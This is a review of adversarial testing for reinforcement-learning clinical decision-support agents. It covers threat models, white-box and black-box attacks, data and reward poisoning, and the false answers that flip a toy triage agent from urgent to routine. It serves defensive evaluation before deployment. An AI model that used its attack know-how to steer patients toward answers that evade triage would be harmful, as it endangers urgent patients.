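# Testing reinforcement-learning decision support against adversarial inputs: threat models, attack success and clinical measures

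## How a decision-support agent learns to ask and decide

A clinical decision-support system takes in information about a patient and gives advice, such as a risk estimate, a likely diagnosis or a treatment to consider. Many of these systems receive all their information at once, while others work step by step, choosing each question or test based on the answers so far. Developers can train a step-by-step system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out sequences of decisions and receives a numerical reward that depends on how they turn out. Adversarial testing means deliberately giving such a system false or manipulated inputs and measuring how far its advice goes wrong. A false answer puts a wrong fact into the system's calculation and, because the system chooses its own questions, may also change what it asks next.

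A single example is the easiest way to learn the field's vocabulary. *Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning* (Shaham, Zahavy and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that asks an adult a handful of survey questions and then predicts whether that person will die within four years. The data came from the National Health Interview Survey, an annual survey of the US population, from 2002 to 2011, linked to national death records. After the researchers dropped people with no follow-up, about 269,000 remained, of whom fewer than 5 percent had died within the four years.

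### The parts of the questionnaire agent

The program has two neural networks. The *agent* chooses which questions to ask, and the *guesser* uses the answers the agent has collected to estimate the probability that the person will die within four years. The agent chooses from 50 survey items that a conventional prediction model had ranked as most useful, such as whether the person has any limitation, has ever been diagnosed with diabetes, has smoked 100 cigarettes, or has lost all their natural teeth.

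The *state* is the patient's *record*, meaning what the agent has been told so far, which may or may not match the patient's true condition. If there are d possible questions, the state is a list of 2d numbers. The first d hold the answers, and the other d hold marks, 1 for a question already asked and 0 for one not yet asked. The marks distinguish an unasked question, which has a 0 in its answer position, from a question whose answer is 0.

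At each step the agent takes one of d + 1 *actions*. It can ask one of the d questions or choose "guess", which hands the record to the guesser and ends the run. An *episode* is one complete run with one patient. It starts with age, sex and race already filled in and ends when the agent guesses or reaches a preset limit on steps. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action (formally, to a probability for each action).

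The *reward* measures how well the agent did. Asking a question earns a small random amount between 0 and 0.1. Guessing earns the probability that the guesser gave to the actual outcome. If the guesser puts the chance of death at 0.874 and the person died, the reward is 0.874; if the person lived, it is 0.126. The researchers can compute this in training because they already know who died. Nobody knows the outcome for a new patient, so the agent acts on what it has learned and receives no reward.

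The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor, here 0.95 per step. Once trained, the agent estimates the Q-value of every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

An example with invented numbers shows how Q-values determine whether the agent asks or stops. Suppose that guessing now would earn 0.80 on average, and that one more question would raise this to 0.90. Guessing has a Q-value of 0.80. Asking and then guessing has a Q-value of 0.05 (the average reward for a question) plus 0.95 × 0.90, which makes 0.905, so the agent asks. If the extra question is useless and the expected reward for guessing stays at 0.80, asking has a Q-value of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81, which is still more than 0.80. By this arithmetic, the reward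 does almost nothing to discourage useless questions, so it must be mainly the limit on steps that keeps the questionnaire short. In practice, the trained agent did sometimes stop early, and for one 83-year-old it guessed without asking anything.

Nobody gives the agent its Q-values. It starts with poor estimates and corrects them against a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r + 0.95 × (the largest Q-value available in the next state), averaged over the possible next states.

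Here s is the state, a is the action and r is the immediate reward. After each step, training adjusts the agent's network to shrink the difference between the two sides of the equation. Shaham and colleagues used a variant, the double deep Q-network, which keeps two copies of the network because a single copy tends to overestimate the value of actions.

The guesser sets the agent's reward while it is itself still learning, so the reward keeps changing as the agent trains. To deal with this, the researchers first trained the guesser on complete questionnaires, then trained the two networks in turns of 1,000 episodes, keeping one fixed while the other learned. Because deaths were rare, they also oversampled them until the agent saw roughly equal numbers of people who died and people who lived. The guesser's probabilities are therefore useful as scores for ranking people, but they are not estimates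 of actual risk. For example, one 20-year-old with no limitations received a score of 0.143, which does not mean a one-in-seven chance of dying within four years.

### One episode, step by step

Shaham and colleagues print the logs of some test episodes, including one for a 67-year-old. The agent first asks about limitations, and the answer is none. This changes two numbers in the state from 0 to 1, the answer position for "not limited" and its mark. The agent then asks about emphysema. The answer is no, so the answer position stays at 0 and only the mark changes. It asks about diabetes (no), weak or failing kidneys in the past year (no), and a code for the respondent's status in the survey. It then guesses survival, with a guesser score of 0.299.

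The person died within the four years, so this is a *missed case*, a patient who needed action but whom the system passed over. (The opposite error, flagging someone who does not need action, is a *false alarm*.) There is no sign of tampering. The agent collected five reassuring answers, but the prediction was still wrong. A tester therefore has to know how often such misses happen with unaltered inputs before blaming any on an attacker.

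In other logs, the questions branch. The agent put the same four questions to a 38-year-old and a 48-year-old of the same recorded sex and race. Their answers differed only on the fourth, about difficulty with social activities. The agent then asked the older person about emergency room visits and the younger one whether anyone in the family needed help with everyday tasks. Age may account for some of that difference, since the agent sees age too. In another pair, aged 54 and 55, the agent asked both people the same six questions, and their answers differed only on liver disease. The 54-year-old scored 0.468 and the 55-year-old 0.282. The one-year age difference is unlikely to explain most of that gap, since the younger person scored higher.

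### How well it predicts

The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who died gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who lived. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The researchers compared the agent with two standard methods at several questionnaire sizes, counting age, sex and race as three of the items. With two or three questions beyond those, a simple decision tree did best. They attribute this to the tree being able to choose all of its items, while three of the agent's were chosen for it. With more questions, the tree began to overfit and got worse, and the agent outperformed it. The agent also beat XGBoost, a strong conventional method, at every size they tried, with XGBoost restricted to a fixed set of the same number of items.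 With seven questions, the agent's AUC was 0.865, which fell to 0.834 when both networks were trained at once instead of in turns.

In a further experiment, the researchers revealed one randomly chosen extra answer at the start of each episode, which put the agent in states that its own choices might not have led to. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.865 to 0.862, which suggests that the agent can handle unfamiliar starting points. The extra answer was always true, so the experiment did not test how the agent responds to false answers.

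*Malaria Likelihood Prediction By Effectively Surveying Households Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a predecessor of this design, an agent that predicted malaria test results with 80 percent accuracy after an average of 2.5 questions. It was as accurate as a fixed survey and asked fewer questions. Kashani, Cohen and Shaham (2025), in *P-CAFE*, applied the approach to hospital records and changed the reward. For each question, the agent now receives the increase in the guesser's probability for the true outcome, divided by the cost of the question where costs are known. It receives nothing for a useless question, which fixes the oddity in the arithmetic above. They also finish training the guesser before the agent starts, so the guesser no longer changes while the agent learns.

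Kashani and colleagues describe the guesser's training as robust. During training they sometimes hid the inputs with the most influence on the prediction, so that the guesser learned to manage without them. This raised the AUC for predicting deaths in hospital from 0.877 to 0.901. Robustness to hidden answers may not extend to false ones, because the marks in the state show which answers are missing, but a false answer looks exactly like a true one.

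### Agents that converse and agents that treat

While a questionnaire agent picks questions from a fixed list, a conversational agent is a language model that writes its own and reads free-text replies, so its state is the conversation so far. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Doctor-R1* (2025) both describe doctor agents trained by reinforcement learning to question a patient over several turns. In *Doctor-R1*, another language model played the patient, and a reward model scored every turn. The agent in *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) can interview the patient, choose among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consult specialists and search the literature, and an episode typically takes 20 or 30 decisions. Zhan and colleagues treat the consultation as *partially observable*, meaning that the agent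 sees only what its questions and tests reveal about the case. In cases with images, a correct diagnosis earns the full reward only if the agent has also obtained the specialist reports on them. It earns 0.1 of the full reward with no reports and 0.55 with a quarter of them. The agent reached the right diagnosis in 37.1 percent of 2,500 cases drawn from published reports of rare diseases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a conversational system, AMIE, with real patients. AMIE took histories by text chat from people with urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice, without access to their health records.

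Treatment agents recommend what to do to the patient, such as what drug dose to give in sepsis, and the action then changes the patient's condition as well as the record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) defines the reinforcement-learning terms for this setting. The state is the patient's condition, described by demographics, vital signs and laboratory tests; the action is a treatment; the patient's own biology determines the next state; and the reward is positive if the patient improves and negative if the patient gets worse or stays the same. Training is harder than for a questionnaire agent, which can practise on old surveys because they already contain the answer to every question it might ask. Records of past care don't show what would have happened under a dose that no doctor gave, and Liu, Ngiam and Feng point out that finding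 out by trial and error on sepsis patients would be unethical. Developers therefore rely on methods that can learn from existing records.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model produce a wrong output. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025), a study of attacks on the Shaham agent, traces the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image with high confidence. Huang and colleagues later showed that the same techniques work against policies trained by reinforcement learning. In a questionnaire, the altered input is one or more false answers. The resulting advice is wrong because the patient's true condition has not changed.

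How an attacker finds such an input depends on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and internal parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how much and in which direction a small change to each input would move the output, and then change the inputs that affect the output most. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

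Black-box access can be enough to mislead a model. Liu describes a method from Papernot and colleagues in which the attacker queries the target many times, trains a substitute model on its outputs, crafts adversarial inputs using full knowledge of the substitute, and then uses them on the target. In their experiment, more than 84 percent of these inputs misled the target.

### A triage agent small enough to check by hand

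Neural networks with 50 possible questions are hard to follow on paper. The agent below is invented, and it has no medical standing whatever, but one can trace every path through it. It sorts patients with chest pain into urgent and routine, and it has three questions:

- Q1: Do you have pain at rest?
- Q2: Does the pain spread to the arm?
- Q3: Are you breathless?

The agent follows a fixed policy and asks every patient exactly two questions. It always starts with Q1, then asks Q2 if the answer is "yes" or Q3 if the answer is "no". It then decides "urgent" if the answer to the second question is "yes" and "routine" if it is "no".

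One hundred patients arrive, in five groups.

| Group | Patients | True answers to Q1, Q2, Q3 | Truly urgent? | Record after honest answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yes, yes, yes | yes | Q1 yes, Q2 yes | urgent |
| B | 10 | yes, yes, no | yes | Q1 yes, Q2 yes | urgent |
| C | 10 | no, no, yes | yes | Q1 no, Q3 yes | urgent |
| D | 60 | no, no, no | no | Q1 no, Q3 no | routine |
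| E | 10 | no, yes, no | no | Q1 no, Q3 no | routine |

When everyone answers honestly, the agent sends all 30 urgent patients to urgent care and all 70 others to routine care. Its *clean performance*, or performance without interference, is 100 out of 100, with no missed cases or false alarms.

The agent does this while leaving a third of the answers uncollected. Groups A and B differ on breathlessness, but their records are identical because the agent never asks them about it. Groups D and E also have identical records, because the agent never asks them whether the pain spreads to the arm. In the notation of the questionnaire agent, with 1 for yes, a patient from group A ends with answers (1, 1, 0) and marks (1, 1, 0). The last answer is 0 even though the patient is breathless, and only the last mark shows that the agent did not ask.

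No patient who answers honestly produces the record "yes" to Q1 followed by "no" to Q2, because all 20 patients with pain at rest also have pain that spreads to the arm. The policy still assigns that record the decision "routine".

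## Who might attack, and how this differs from attacks on image classifiers

That last record matters only if someone has a reason to produce it. A patient with pain at rest who wants to go home could produce it by denying that the pain spreads to the arm. A *threat model* is a statement, written before testing starts, of who might attack, what they know, what they can change and when, and what they want. Without one, a tester who finds a successful attack cannot say whether any real person could carry it out.

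### From a single image to a consultation

The standard threat model for adversarial attacks concerns image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the attacker's problem as a search for an altered image x′:

minimise ‖x − x′‖, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original image, f is the classifier, and the double bars measure the size of the change. The attacker wants the smallest change that gives a different label, so that nobody looking at the picture notices it. The attacker acts once, and the attack ends when the classifier outputs a label.

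Someone attacking the triage agent changes answers, not pixels. The smallest change is from "no" to "yes", which anyone can see in the record, though nobody can tell from the word "yes" alone that it is false. Liu points out that simple medical checks can catch some false answers, so the attacker must be limited to plausible changes rather than invisible ones.

A false answer can also change the next question. The agent rightly classifies a patient in group C, who is breathless but has no pain at rest, as urgent. If this patient exaggerates and claims pain at rest, the agent asks whether the pain spreads to the arm instead of asking about breathlessness, the one symptom that would have led to urgent care. The patient truthfully says no, and the decision is "routine". The same false answer from a patient in group E, whose pain does spread to the arm, changes the decision from "routine" to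 "urgent".

Timing therefore matters, and the worst moment is hard to guess. Liu expects early errors in a questionnaire to do the most damage, since they affect every later question. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern in an invented cybersecurity game, where an agent trained by reinforcement learning had to map a defended network and break into a target. The researchers simulated an attacker who falsified one item in what the agent saw, at one step, and then played out the rest of the game. For the most influential item, a false value in the first two steps tended to leave this attacker worse off, while one at steps 10 and 15 helped the attacker most. A network game is very different from a clinic, but the result is a good reason to test every step.

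The limit on the attacker also has to cover the whole episode, whereas an image attack needs only a limit per image. If a questionnaire test allowed one false answer per question, the attacker could falsify the entire record, so the *attack budget* counts the false answers in a complete consultation.

An agent that asks questions reveals more than a classifier does, because the user sees which question follows each answer, and that is a clue to the agent's policy. A user could learn everything the triage agent does in four visits, one for each pair of answers. Nobody could map an agent with 50 possible questions that way, but a regular user might still notice which answers lead to questions about emergencies.

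A person may also read the record, or see the patient. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (Pather, Mash and van Hoving, 2025) reports interviews with 20 senior doctors in South Africa, one of whom described patients who arrived slumped in a wheelchair, then got up and sat in an ordinary chair as soon as a nurse had triaged them. Staff in the room can notice that, but an agent that receives only answers cannot. The protection a human reader gives depends on the workload. *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of digital triage at three English general practices. At one of them, all requests, which could exceed 300 in a day, went to a single triage doctor, or to two on Monday mornings. One doctor handling 300 requests over a ten-hour day would have two minutes for each.

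Treatment agents also differ from image classifiers because their actions change the patient. A false observation does not itself change the patient's condition and, as Schott and colleagues note, has an effect only if it changes the agent's decision. If a false questionnaire answer produces bad advice and someone notices in time, running the system again with the true answer corrects the advice. But if a sensor falsely reports high glucose and the patient receives the insulin the agent recommends, the patient's real glucose falls, and it doesn't recover just because the sensor starts working again. The agent then receives true readings from a patient whom the attack has already made worse.

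### Points of entry

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for attacks on such systems: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. In a clinic, the agent receives observations through patients' answers, health records and sensors. The training data and the reward shape the policy before it is used with patients.

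| Point of entry | Plausible actor and motive | Knowledge | Reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient answers | Patient who wants faster care, or who wants to avoid admission or a diagnosis | Own condition; anything learned from earlier use | Own answers, in one consultation at a time | Documented with human staff and standard questionnaires |
| Health record | Clinician or billing staff seeking payment; insurer avoiding it; intruder seeking money or disruption | Billing rules; possibly the type of model | One record or many | Dishonest billing documented; edits designed to fool a clinical agent hypothetical |
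| Sensors and images | Clinic owner, insurer or company running a drug trial, with money at stake | Possibly a similar model | Every reading from one device, or every file passing through | Shown in the laboratory; clinical scenarios hypothetical |
| Training data | Data supplier or insider who wants to favour a product or cause harm | How the developer collects data | Every later patient | Hypothetical scenario |
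| Reward | Insider who can change the scoring or the recorded outcomes, for similar reasons | How the developer trains the agent | Every later patient | Hypothetical scenario |

Interference with the training data or the reward is called *poisoning*, and testing a finished agent will not normally reveal it. To measure its effect, a tester has to corrupt some of the data, train the agent again and compare the two versions. The Shaham agent is particularly vulnerable because the guesser sets its reward, so a falsified death record would both mislead the guesser and reward the agent for the wrong thing. Poisoning may also occur without an attacker. If clinics exaggerate diagnoses to increase their payments, a treatment agent trained on their records learns from the exaggerations too.

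### The argument from incentives

The best-known argument for taking attackers in medicine seriously is financial. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, noted that the US health economy was worth about $3.3 trillion in 2016 and that fraud cost an estimated $272 billion at most in 2011. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying, which would give whoever supplied the image a reason to alter it. They also thought medicine was unusually vulnerable because specialists disagree about borderline cases, which makes altered borderline images hard to catch, and because hospitals are slow to update their software.

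To show that such attacks would work, they trained three image classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of moles. One attack made a tiny change to every pixel, and the other added a visible patch designed to work on any image. They built the white-box versions of both attacks using the target model itself. They built the black-box versions using a separately trained model of the same design, then tried them on the target. As a control, they pasted in patches from ordinary images that the model had classified with the most confidence.

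| Accuracy (%) | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Tiny pixel changes, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiny pixel changes, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |
| Designed patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Designed patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

Under these attacks the models were right less often than a coin toss, so the attacks pushed them systematically to the wrong answer. Liu gives the success rates in this work as 15 to 25 percent, and infers from higher rates on the questionnaire agent that models of tabular data are more vulnerable than models of images. The original figures don't support that comparison, since the white-box pixel attack left no image correctly classified.

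The clinical scenarios in the 2018 paper are hypothetical, though some start from real events. A Florida dermatologist went to prison for performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a similar doctor who alters mole photographs to defeat an insurer's classifier, which checks every photograph. They also imagined an insurer that alters mildly abnormal retinal images to pay for fewer operations.

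In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) wrote that nobody had yet found cutting-edge adversarial attacks in health care. They did report that a cruder practice, "upcoding", was rampant. In upcoding, a provider bills for a more expensive service related to the one performed. The choice of codes can also change an insurer's decision even if every code on the claim is true. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues described a grey area of this kind, in which the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse claims for the syndrome.

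Attackers can also have mixed motives. In one hypothetical case, a doctor is certain that a patient needs an opioid but expects an algorithm to refuse it, so the doctor adds phrases to the record to get the prescription approved. A threat model that lists only criminals would miss this doctor.

The 2019 article proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each image or data file when it is captured, so that investigators could detect later changes. For a questionnaire, this would reveal edits made to the record afterwards by an insider or intruder. It would not reveal that a patient lied when answering, because the fingerprint would be taken from the false answers.

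*Jekyll* (2021), a study of how generative models could help fraudsters attack image-based diagnosis, describes health-care security as lacking overall, which leaves medical data open to tampering. An intruder with access to stored records could change many of them. But unless the intruder can also interfere with live consultations, the agent has already chosen its questions, so only its final advice can change.

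### What patients do already

More recent studies document people shaping their answers without help from an algorithm. Dorata, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, interviewed 12 people aged 18 to 26 about mental health assessments in the UK. One had put about 10 for every item on a questionnaire because he believed a lower score would not qualify him for support. Another had lied about her state of mind because she expected the truth to get her admitted to hospital. These interviews show that people may exaggerate or understate their symptoms in the same kind of assessment, but 12 interviews can't show how common this is.

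Clinicians told Pather and colleagues that some patients faked symptoms such as chest pain to move up the queue. Long waits gave them a motive. At one hospital in the study, a doctor estimated that patients in the second most urgent category waited two to four hours on average, and said that non-urgent patients quite often waited more than 16. Brenman and colleagues found that patients in the English practices had learned which words signal urgency, which is a kind of black-box attack.

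A patient's livelihood can also depend on their answers to medical questions. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* reports an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots, of whom 346 (28.3 percent) did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing the certificate they need to fly. About 54 percent would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career. The survey measured willingness to disclose, so it doesn't give a rate of false answers. But it suggests that how much people conceal when asked the same questions depends on what happens to those who answer truthfully.

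Other false answers are honest mistakes. In *Patients' Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation*, Swedish patients found it hard to answer an automated symptom checker accurately. They worried about ending up in the wrong line of questioning with no way back, and several logged out and started again. A mistake can produce the same record as a lie, but people who make mistakes are not looking for the most damaging answer, so a tester should measure random errors separately from attacks. Being able to restart also gives a dishonest patient as many attempts as an honest one.

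None of these studies involved an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They show that people act on these motives, but not how often a given agent would be fooled.

### How much should the test assume the attacker knows?

Liu tested the questionnaire agent with white-box attacks because they pose the greatest threat, but acknowledged that black-box attacks are closer to real attacks. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer imaging, lists its reliance on white-box attacks as a limitation because black-box attacks may be common in practice.

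White-box tests are useful because they can bound the worst case. If a tester with full knowledge of the agent finds the most damaging attack possible, no patient limited to the same changes can do more damage, however much they know. This bound holds only if the search is complete. A tester can try every false answer on the triage agent, but on a large agent a search may miss the worst one. The result then shows only that damage at least this bad is possible, and a low success rate may just mean that the search was weak.

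But few attackers have such access. A patient who wants to be seen sooner does not have the agent's parameters and would have no use for its gradients. A white-box success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks will work in a real clinic. The image experiments show that the effect of removing the attacker's access to the model can vary widely. For tiny pixel changes, it raised accuracy from 0 to 37.9 percent on skin images, but only from 0 to 0.01 percent on retinal ones. Bissey and colleagues also tried attacks built for one agent on others, and found that success depended mainly on which agent was the target. A tester can't assume that a new agent will be as easy or as hard to attack from outside as the last one.

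Part of the disagreement comes from conflating what an attacker knows with what the attacker can change. A white-box attacker who can alter all 50 inputs at once is unrealistic on both counts. One who can give a single false answer has unrealistic knowledge, but any patient could give the same answer by luck or on a friend's advice. It makes sense to use full knowledge of the model to find the damaging lies, and then to measure how many attempts an outsider would need to find them, with the same attack budget in both tests. Full knowledge of the model should not include knowledge of the future. Patients know their own true answers, but an intruder who interferes halfway through a consultation does not know what the patient will say next.

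A system need not withstand every white-box attack to be worth using. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) attributes a more modest standard to Wiens and colleagues, who proposed a roadmap for machine learning in health care in 2019. Under that standard, nobody should deploy a clinical model without some adversarial evaluation.

### A threat model for the triage agent

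For the triage agent, the dispute over access hardly matters, because an attacker can learn the whole policy in four visits. The threat model below covers two kinds of patient with opposite aims. Testers should report results for each kind separately, since one causes false alarms and the other causes missed cases. The test should also include two groups who are not trying to mislead the agent into a wrong decision: patients who make honest mistakes, and urgent patients who exaggerate to make sure of being seen, like the one in group C who ends up in routine care.

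| | Patient who wants to be seen sooner | Patient who wants to avoid admission |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Groups D and E: 70 patients, none urgent | Groups A, B and C: 30 patients, all urgent |
| Motive | Long waits for routine care | Fear of being kept in hospital |
| Knowledge | Own true answers and the full policy | Same |
| Can change | Own answers to the questions the agent asks | Same |
| Cannot change | The policy, the final decision rule, other people's records | Same |
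| When | During the consultation, at either question; the agent chooses its second question from the answer it received | Same |
| Attack budget | One false answer per episode | Same |
| Plausibility limit | Provisionally none: any "yes" or "no" | Same |
| Aim | "Urgent" for a patient who is not urgent (false alarm) | "Routine" for a patient who is urgent (missed case) |
| Who is harmed | Urgent patients who wait longer | The patient, whose treatment comes late |
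| Human check | A nurse sees the patient after the decision; the test scores the agent's decision before that | Same |
| Evidence for the motive | Faked symptoms at triage, in Pather and colleagues | Concealment to avoid admission, in Dorata and colleagues |
| Outside this test | Intruders, edited records, poisoned training data or reward | Same |

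## Which false answers the test should allow

The triage agent's threat model provisionally lets a patient answer "yes" or "no" to any question, whether or not the answer is true. A longer questionnaire also covers ages, scores and diagnoses, and the tester has to define which false records count as attacks. The *permitted set* is every record that an attacker may produce from one patient's true answers. An attack success rate depends on this set as much as on the agent, because a larger set gives the attacker more records to try.

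### Why distance works badly for answers

Research on images usually defines the permitted set as a ball of radius epsilon (ε), meaning every input x′ that lies close enough to the true input x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The usual measure of distance is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single number. A small limit on this distance, ε, lets the attacker alter every pixel, but only slightly. This hides the change and keeps the picture's correct label the same, since faint specks do not turn a healthy retina into a diseased one. A questionnaire does not need a small limit to keep its correct label the same, because a false answer does not change the patient's condition.

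Liu scaled all answers to run from −1 to 1 and tried seven values of ε between 0.1 and 2. If "no" is −1 and "yes" is 1, an ε of 0.1 lets the attacker change "no" to −0.9, which nobody can give as an answer. An ε of 2 lets the attacker change "no" to "yes". The L∞ limit applies to each item separately, so the attacker can do the same to every other item at once. Liu describes values up to 0.3 as minor measurement errors or natural variation. That makes sense for age, where 0.1 is about three years on a range of 18 to 85, but not for a yes/no item.

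Rounding each altered value to the nearest real answer does not help. If ε is below 1, every altered "no" rounds back to "no", and if ε is above 1, the attacker can flip every answer. Four of Liu's seven ε values would therefore allow no false yes/no answers, two would allow all of them, and 1.0 is exactly on the boundary.

The choice of distance also affects how many answers an attacker can change. Liu used the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single item, for some attacks and the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, for others. Flipping one yes/no item moves the record by 2 under either norm. Flipping two moves it by √(4 + 4), or about 2.83, under L2, but still by 2 under L∞. At an ε of 2, an L2 attacker can therefore flip only one such item, while an L∞ attacker can flip them all.

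Shaham and colleagues used *one-hot* coding, which gives each possible answer to a multiple-choice question its own column, with a 1 for the chosen answer and a 0 for the rest. Liu's list of 50 items includes four columns from one question about general health and two from the question about smoking 100 cigarettes. An attack that changes columns separately can produce a record of someone in both excellent and poor health. To prevent this, the tester should change the answer to the original question and then recompute all its columns.

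*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that changing a category always adds a large, fixed distance, while a small change to a number can fool the model and add much less. A distance limit therefore also distorts the test by favouring changes to items such as age and body mass index, whether or not patients lie about them.

Distance can be a misleading measure of an attack even when the agent sees images. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that attacks kept within a fixed distance of the true image barely change what it means. In a driving simulator, such an attack added visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were. Sun and colleagues concluded that existing defences had looked strong because they were tested against weak attacks.

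### Other limits, tried on one record

Suppose a 68-year-old who wants to avoid admission has chest pain at rest, rates it 7 out of 10, has diabetes and uses insulin. The table shows six false records and how each fares under six possible limits. The two consistency rules are that the pain score is 0 if and only if there is no pain, and that only people with diabetes use insulin. The costs, the limits and the figures in the last two columns are invented.

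| False record | Largest change on the −1 to 1 scale | False answers | Cost | Breaks a rule? | Honest patients with a similar record, per 10,000 | Patients like this one who would give it, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain score 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | no | 20 | 80 |
| No pain, score still 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 2 |
| No pain, score 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | no | 90 | 30 |
| Age 40 | 0.84 | 1 | 10 | no | 4 | 0 |
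| No diabetes, still on insulin | 2 | 1 | 4 | yes | 0 | 3 |
| No diabetes, no insulin | 2 | 2 | 8 | no | 150 | 10 |
| *Permitted if* | *at most 1* | *at most 1* | *at most 2* | *no* | *at least 5* | *at least 5* |

The perturbation ball allows the 68-year-old patient to claim to be 40 but not to deny being in pain, even though denying pain would be easier.

A limit on the number of false answers is easy to state and check. Bissey and colleagues limited changes to one item per run as part of a broader standard, which requires that the altered observation be a possible state, that the change affect few items, and that attacks be rare over time. But a count gives a false age the same weight as a false pain score. It can also count one lie more than once. Denying the pain convincingly takes two false answers here, but only one if the agent skips the score after a "no". The tester should therefore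 count the answers that the patient gives.

**Costs.** Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, proposed measuring changes by their cost to the attacker instead of by distance. Each change has a cost, the costs can be summed, and the attacker has a fixed budget. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and a change of category counts as one change however many columns it affects. In the table, changing age costs 10 because the clinic has the patient's date of birth, and changing pain costs 1 because only the patient can feel it.

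The attacker's budget strongly affects the result. In tests on payment-fraud detectors, Kireev and colleagues' attack succeeded 45 percent of the time with a budget of 10, 57 percent with 30, and 68 percent with no limit. They used financial costs, and nobody has equivalent figures for giving false answers to a clinic. But they note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, so if a tester is unsure how hard an answer is to fake, it is safer to treat the answer as easy to fake.

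*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rules about single items, such as "this answer must be yes or no", from rules about how items relate. Its software finds the second kind by looking in existing data for combinations that almost never occur. It then searches for a false record that causes the model to make an error, obeys the rules and stays within a limit on how much is changed.

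A set of rules can fail by rejecting real records or by accepting impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both failures on a bank's marketing data. To create impossible records, they broke known relations, for example by recording the outcome of an earlier campaign for a customer the bank had never contacted.

| Number of mined rules | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|
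| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The test needs enough rules to exclude impossible records, which would otherwise count as successful attacks and make the model look weaker than it is. But if the rules also exclude records that real people have, the model will look stronger than it is.

Medical rules written by hand have the same problem. One of the 247 rules in Liu's system caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, which would exclude many people with high blood pressure. Repairing a record that breaks a rule can also introduce false answers. In one of Liu's examples, the repair changes a non-smoker with severe lung disease to a former smoker. The attack budget should count any answers changed in this way.

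**Rarity.** A tester can instead estimate how common the whole record is among honest patients. The estimate must use the joint frequency of the answers, because "no diabetes" and "uses insulin" are each common but almost never belong to the same person. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) includes fit with the data's distribution as one of four measures of how inconspicuous an attack is. The others include closeness to the original and the number of changed items. However, a rarity limit can exclude honest patients with unusual records. In the table, 4 in 10,000 honest patients resemble the "age 40" record, and a limit of 5 in 10,000 would treat them all as implausible.

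Another option is to allow only the false answers that real patients have been found to give reasonably often. The rates must apply to whole records, because a patient who lies about one thing tends to lie about related things. If 2 percent of patients deny having diabetes and 2 percent deny using insulin, multiplying the two rates gives 0.04 percent who deny both. If the same people tell both lies, the true figure is 2 percent, which is 50 times as high.

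### How often patients misreport

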